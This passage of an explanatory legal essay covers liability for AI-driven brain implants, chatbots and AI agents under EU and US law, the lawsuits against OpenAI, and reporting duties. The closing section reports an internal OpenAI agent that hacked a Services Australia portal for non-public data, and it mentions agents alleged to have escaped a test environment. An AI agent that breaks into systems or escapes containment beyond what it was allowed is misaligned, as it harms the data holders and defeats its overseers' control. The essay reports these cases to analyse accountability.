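The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Its original wording covered products launched *after* that date, and the old rules covered those launched *before* it, so neither would have applied to a product launched on the day itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap by changing "9 December" to "8 December". Member states must write the rules into national law, so a patient will sue under, for example, Dutch or Spanish law.

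Software now counts as a product, whether it runs inside an implant or on a company's servers. Information is not a product, and the rules also exclude free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, which is open-source, so a person harmed by a similar agent might have no claim against OpenClaw's developers. The company that sold access to the underlying AI model would be a more likely defendant.

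Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. A maker therefore cannot refuse to pay compensation because of the unpredictability that led Matthias to argue that there is a responsibility gap.

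Under the old rules, a maker could often avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after sale. That defence now fails if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the maker's control. A maker that can still send updates has control for this purpose. Tesink and colleagues argued that designers lose control as an algorithm learns, but that argument will seldom help a company in a product liability case.

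### Patient X sues the maker

Suppose surgeons give X her implant in 2027. It starts stimulating her reward circuits, and she gambles away her savings. Her claim would go roughly as follows.

1. **Damage.** Euphoria alone is not enough. The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so X needs a diagnosis, such as mania. She can then also claim for material losses that result from the illness, which may include the savings.
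2. **Defect.** She would argue that nobody expects a treatment for depression to move to the reward circuits by itself. Mentioning mania in a leaflet would not be enough to protect the maker, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.
3. **Evidence.** Once X has made her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant records, in a form she can understand if that is proportionate. If the maker refuses, the court must presume a defect.
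4. **Presumptions.** If the records are too complex for X to prove her case, she need only show that a defect, or its role in her illness, is likely. She does not have to explain how the algorithm works. The maker can try to rebut the presumption.
5. **Defences.** The maker could argue that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That would be difficult here, because doctors already knew that overstimulating the reward system can cause mania.
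6. **X's own conduct.** The court may reduce her compensation if her own fault contributed to the harm. It may not reduce the maker's liability because a third party, such as her doctor, contributed too.

Nothing X signed can limit the maker's liability to her, so her consent form matters much less here than it did in deciding whether the stimulation infringed her rights.

People who never used the device can also claim. If a defective implant caused Ms Q to swerve into the bus stop, the people she injured could sue its maker. Her part in the accident would not reduce what the maker owes them, because she is a third party to their claim.

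The main limit is the kind of harm that counts. Assuming a court finds a defect, the results would probably be:

| What happens | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| X becomes manic and a psychiatrist diagnoses it | Yes |
| X feels unlike herself but has no diagnosable illness | No |
| Ms Q injures people at a bus stop | Yes |
| Nora's assistant wipes her family photos and she pays to recover them | Yes |
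| Nora's AI agent sells her car for half its value | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Nora's chatbot worsens the quarrel with her brother | No |

Most of the harms that worry philosophers of joint action, such as alienation or a gradual change of values, therefore fall outside the directive. *Why we turn to AI systems*, from the European think tank CFG, recommends measuring effects on people's capacities before they reach a clinical threshold. That would suit a regulator better than a court, which needs to know how much to award and to whom.

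Nora's assistant is a product, but the advice it gives may count as information. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though a column in it wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot composes its advice for one person, in response to what that person has told it. Courts have not settled whether this difference makes bad advice a defect in the software.

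### A device with no normal version

İpek and colleagues, writing in *AI & Society* in 2026, object that the directive still focuses on identifiable technical defects and relatively stable products. They think it handles three aspects of AI-driven brain-computer interfaces badly: value judgements built into the algorithm, continuous adaptation after sale, and responsibility spread along a chain of companies.

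The directive counts learning in the assessment of defects, and a maker that controls the software cannot blame later changes, so the objection about adaptation is too strong if it means that the directive ignores learning. Proof is a more serious problem. A court may presume a causal link when the damage is typical of the defect, which, according to the preamble, it should judge mainly from similar cases. It may also treat a device as defective because another from the same production series was. After X's implant has adapted to her for two years, there may be no similar cases, and other devices in the series may be poor evidence of how hers now behaves. She would then have to rely on the rule for excessively difficult cases, which gives the judge more discretion.

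The objection about value judgements is the strongest. Suppose an implant keeps a man's mood within a narrow range, and he feels nothing at his daughter's wedding. The algorithm has no bug, but someone chose how much joy to give up to prevent sadness, and a court would have to decide whether that choice made the device unsafe. Even if it did, he would need a medically recognised injury to succeed in a claim.

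Responsibility along the chain is partly settled. If a defective component harms a patient, the patient can claim full compensation from either the component's maker or the maker of the finished device, and the companies can then dispute how to split the cost.

İpek and colleagues want to supplement the directive with transparency, traceability and insurance. Insurance would help the man at the wedding only if it paid without proof of a defect, and someone would still have to decide what his loss was worth.

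### What a clinician has to get right

The directive is aimed at makers and suppliers, not at doctors who use a product properly. Claims against doctors usually depend on negligence, meaning that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and this harmed the patient. In England, a doctor generally meets the standard if a responsible body of medical opinion would support the treatment. The doctor must also tell the patient about risks that would matter to them.

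X's doctor did not choose the new pattern of stimulation, so a court could not find her negligent for choosing it. It could examine what she controlled, such as whether she explained the risk of mania, set the available limits, read the device's alerts and acted when X's family reported strange behaviour. A doctor who learned of the new pattern on Monday and left it running until Friday would have a much weaker defence than one whose device never reported it.

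Opaque systems make the standard harder to define. According to *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (2024), it can be impossible to understand how such systems reach their results, which leaves patients, doctors and makers unsure who will be responsible for injuries. A doctor could face a claim for following a bad recommendation or for rejecting a good one. If Douer and Meyer are right that a rational person adds little to a much better machine, penalising every failure to overrule it would make the doctor a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little control over.

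Hospitals are often better defendants than individual doctors. Portolano's *AI and healthcare*, a law firm's note on Italy, explains that a patient can bring a contractual claim against the hospital, which probably has more money than the doctor. The hospital also chooses the system, trains staff and decides how many patients each doctor monitors. The bioethics committees of Portugal, Spain and Italy are also concerned with protecting patients, and their joint opinion, the Comité de Bioética de España's *Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (2026), describes liability as a guarantee for the people involved, particularly the most vulnerable.

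American patients may have nobody else to sue. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Bereitschaftspotential effect* (2021), a maker that followed Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements generally cannot be sued on claims that would conflict with them. The protection is strongest for devices that have gone through the FDA's full approval process, as the main implanted brain stimulators have. Patients can still sue a maker for breaking the FDA's rules. In the EU, following a legal requirement protects a maker only if the requirement itself caused the defect.

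### After an update

Software updates make it harder to tell who is responsible, because several parties can change a device after surgery. The likely answers under the EU rules and ordinary negligence law are:

| What went wrong | Who would normally answer |
|---|---|
| The maker's update causes overstimulation | The maker |
| The learning algorithm drifts into a harmful pattern | The maker, if it controls the software |
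| An add-on that the maker authorised is faulty | The maker and the add-on's supplier |
| A clinic installs unauthorised software that changes what the device does and creates a new risk | The clinic, which may count as the maker of the modified device |
| A clinician enters the wrong setting | The clinician or hospital |
| A patient carelessly refuses a safety update | The maker, but the court may reduce the compensation or refuse it |

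A clinician does not become a maker by adjusting a threshold at a check-up. Where product safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger.

Learning can amount to a substantial modification, which restarts the period for bringing claims. That period normally ends ten years after a product reaches the market, so a patient whose implant is 11 years old would want to show that it had changed substantially, while the maker would argue that it had foreseen such learning from the beginning.

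### Blaming the AI agent

Since 1 January 2026, *California AB 316* (2025) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". They may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability (Civil Code section 1714.46).

AB 316 creates no new duty, since Californians were already responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) analysis explains. Someone in California who ran an agent like MJ Rathbun could not argue in their defense that the agent had decided to publish the attack, but they could still argue that nobody in their position would have foreseen it. That is a form of Matthias's argument, so AB 316 narrows the responsibility gap without closing it. The defense would be much weaker if the agent published a second harmful post.

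Some lawyers would instead borrow the law of principal and agent, which governs people who act for others. If Nora authorises an estate agent to sell her flat, a sale within that authority binds her. A sale outside it may also bind her if she led the buyer to reasonably believe that the agent had the authority. She can then recover her loss from the agent, who has a duty to follow her instructions.

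An AI agent can bind its user to a contract, and US state laws on electronic transactions have long recognised contracts that software forms without human review. But the agent has no legal personality, so it cannot agree to serve anyone, owe duties or pay damages. If Nora's AI agent sells her car for half its value, the buyer may be able to keep the car, and Nora cannot sue the agent. The EU directive would not help her either, because her loss is purely financial. She would have to rely on consumer law or her contract with the company that supplied the agent.

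Courts have been unwilling to let companies treat their software as a separate party. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt, whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The same year, an American judge allowed a discrimination claim to proceed on the theory that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, was an agent of the employers who used it. The theory assigned that role to the company, which can pay damages, rather than to its software.

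The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as "risky agents without intentions" and propose to judge them by objective standards of behaviour. A court would compare what Nora's agent did with what a reasonable human agent would have done, and hold the people who designed, deployed or used it responsible if it fell short. The court would not need to ask what the software intended, but it would still have to decide whether Nora or the company should pay.

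### Suing over what a chatbot said

Families in the United States are testing in court how far a company is responsible for what a person does after long conversations with its chatbot. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described suits in San Francisco alleging that ChatGPT drove people to self-harm and suicide. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father says that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a flourishing life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, and that ChatGPT led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, filed that suit and two others in October.

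Another suit concerns more ordinary advice. Bowen Wan had epilepsy and died in 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, her parents allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure drug. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, she went from 400 milligrams a day to none. No court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

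Eight state attorneys general also announced separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The suits have many identical passages, and many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media.

The suits over violence extend the claims to victims who never used the chatbot. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at a school, and then herself. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that staff and students were joining seven earlier suits by victims' families in a California federal court. OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss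 Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026).

All these plaintiffs face the same obstacle, because courts have traditionally treated a person's free and deliberate act, including suicide, as breaking the causal link to what others did earlier. There are exceptions when the act was foreseeable or the defendant had a duty to prevent it. In 1976, for example, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist may have to protect someone a patient threatens. OpenAI said after the shooting that it had banned the shooter's account the previous June but had not told the police, because the account did not meet its threshold for a report. The ban will make it easier for the plaintiffs to show that the company could foresee violence.

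A company can also blame the user, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it answered an earlier suit over a teenager's suicide by pointing to his misuse of ChatGPT. AB 316 allows evidence about how fault divides between the parties, so companies can still make this argument. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors sometimes shifted an AI system's share of the blame to the victim, so how judges instruct juries on this point could affect the outcome.

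None of this is a settled rule. In 2025 a Florida judge allowed a mother's suit against Character.AI, a maker of chatbot companions, to proceed, but the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026. In early December it was still unresolved whether OpenAI was liable for the deaths and the shooting.

### Duties that apply before anyone is hurt

Lawsuits come too late for the people in these cases, but regulators can impose duties in advance. The EU AI Act contains two that are relevant to joint actions.

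The first, in force since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The preamble mentions brain-machine interfaces as one means of doing this, and allows lawful medical treatment with consent. The threshold is high. A chatbot that flatters Nora into sending a cool email has probably not caused significant harm, and it is hard to call flattery purposeful when it emerges from training on users' approval.

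The second duty is human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, resist trusting it too much, override it and stop it. An implant that relies on AI would normally be high-risk, but an ordinary email assistant would not. A public authority that used AI to decide who gets welfare benefits would have to meet the duty, but Nora's charity probably would not, because it is a private body.

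These rules were due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk uses and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025, set later dates of December 2027 and August 2028. AIhub, a website about AI research, calls this a regulatory retreat and notes that the EU has also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue operators for their own fault. The family that the charity turned away will have to rely on national law, without the disclosure rules and presumptions available to X.

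The FDA has developed a more specific tool for medical AI, the predetermined change control plan. In its application, a maker can describe the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The plan can cover devices that adapt differently to different patients.

Such a plan could have protected X, for example by allowing the algorithm to vary the timing and strength of stimulation within the serotonin system but requiring a new application before it stimulated the reward circuits. The plan would also give a court something to compare the device with, which would help because an adapted implant has no normal version. But it would not replace X's own renewed consent.

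UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, is broader and not binding. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, advises against non-therapeutic use in children and young people, and warns against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity. It also calls for closer regulation of products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction. Patients cannot sue under the Recommendation, but governments can write its ideas into law.

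### Logs and privacy

Most of these rules work only if someone can find out later what the person and the machine each contributed. Ordinary records, such as Nora's sent email or Ivo's printed "yes", often do not show this.

A useful log would keep the contributions separate:

| System | What the person contributed | What the system contributed |
|---|---|---|
| X's implant | Her consent, any override and reported symptoms | The detected state, software version and stimulation pattern |
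| Ivo's speech decoder | The score from his brain signal, and any correction | The language model's score and its weight |
| Nora's email agent | Her instruction, edits and approval | The draft, model version, stored memories and actions taken |

The EU rules encourage such records. If the law requires a product to log its operation and it cannot, a court must presume that the product was defective. But a log does not record what Nora had decided before she opened the program, or whether Ivo endorsed a word because it was right or because he was too tired to correct it.

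Logs can also expose people's private lives. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, a California judge ordered the shooter's conversations made public, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that OpenAI had tried to prevent this. The records may show whether the chatbot encouraged the shooter or only answered her, which matters to the victims. A similar order in a case about depression could make years of someone's private thoughts public, and a brain recording could reveal things the patient never chose to tell anyone.

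Keeping less data would reduce the risk. X's implant could store the software version, the detected state and the pulses it delivered, and delete the raw brain signal after a short time. An investigator could tell that the implant had switched to stimulating the reward circuits, but not whether it had misread her brain. The European Union's directive limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, so a judge can order an extract for the parties' experts instead of releasing everything.

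### Vetoes that people can use

A veto gives the person control over an output only if they notice it in time, understand it and still want to stop it. X's implant can prevent all three, because it acts within seconds, she cannot see the pattern, and once she is euphoric she may not want it to stop. Giving her doctor the veto solves the problem of her euphoria, but the implant still acts too quickly. AIhub notes that AI agents can also act faster than a human overseer can intervene.

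Asking people to approve every action does not solve the problem either. A seizure stimulator acts far too often for its user to approve each action, and people can lose interest when a machine keeps acting for them, as some of Tanaka and colleagues' volunteers did. Someone who approves 200 agent actions a day will probably stop reading them. The company could then point to the approvals as evidence that the user was in control.

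Vetoes are more useful when they are rare and the default is safe. A device could stay within fixed limits and return to a known open-loop setting if a patient or doctor presses stop, since switching it off might bring back severe symptoms. Nora's agent could sort her mail freely but wait for approval before sending money, deleting files or writing to someone for the first time. This requires the designer to predict which actions matter. A message to her brother would not need approval under these rules, even though it is the one she would most want to read before it was sent.

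### Notice: the Medicare breach

When a veto fails, the people affected can protect themselves only if someone tells them. Notification can be slow, as an incident in Australia showed. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the Medicare health scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient-level records.

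No human had asked for a break-in, and nobody suffered an injury that the EU's product rules would cover if they applied. Being told promptly was therefore most of what the agency could ask for. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from documents that the government released to parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
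| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national security bodies have been informed | 92 |

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's own procedures suited malicious attacks and were not designed for an incident of this kind, and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reported the government's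 plans on 10 November, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that they include significant penalties. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

Makers of medical devices in the EU generally have at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. A similar rule would have brought OpenAI's email forward by about two weeks, but it would not have shortened the first 54 days, when the company apparently did not know. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in a separate California suit, alleges that the company also took days to discover that hundreds of its agents had escaped a test environment in July. If the deadline runs only from when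 a company learns of an incident, a company that rarely checks its logs gets more time. The rule would also need to require prompt checks, starting with agents that run without the usual safeguards.

The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. X's clinic could likewise miss an alert about a new stimulation pattern if it arrived among hundreds of routine messages on a Friday evening. Such an alert should go to an on-call doctor and to a relative X has chosen, because by then X may feel too well to report anything wrong.
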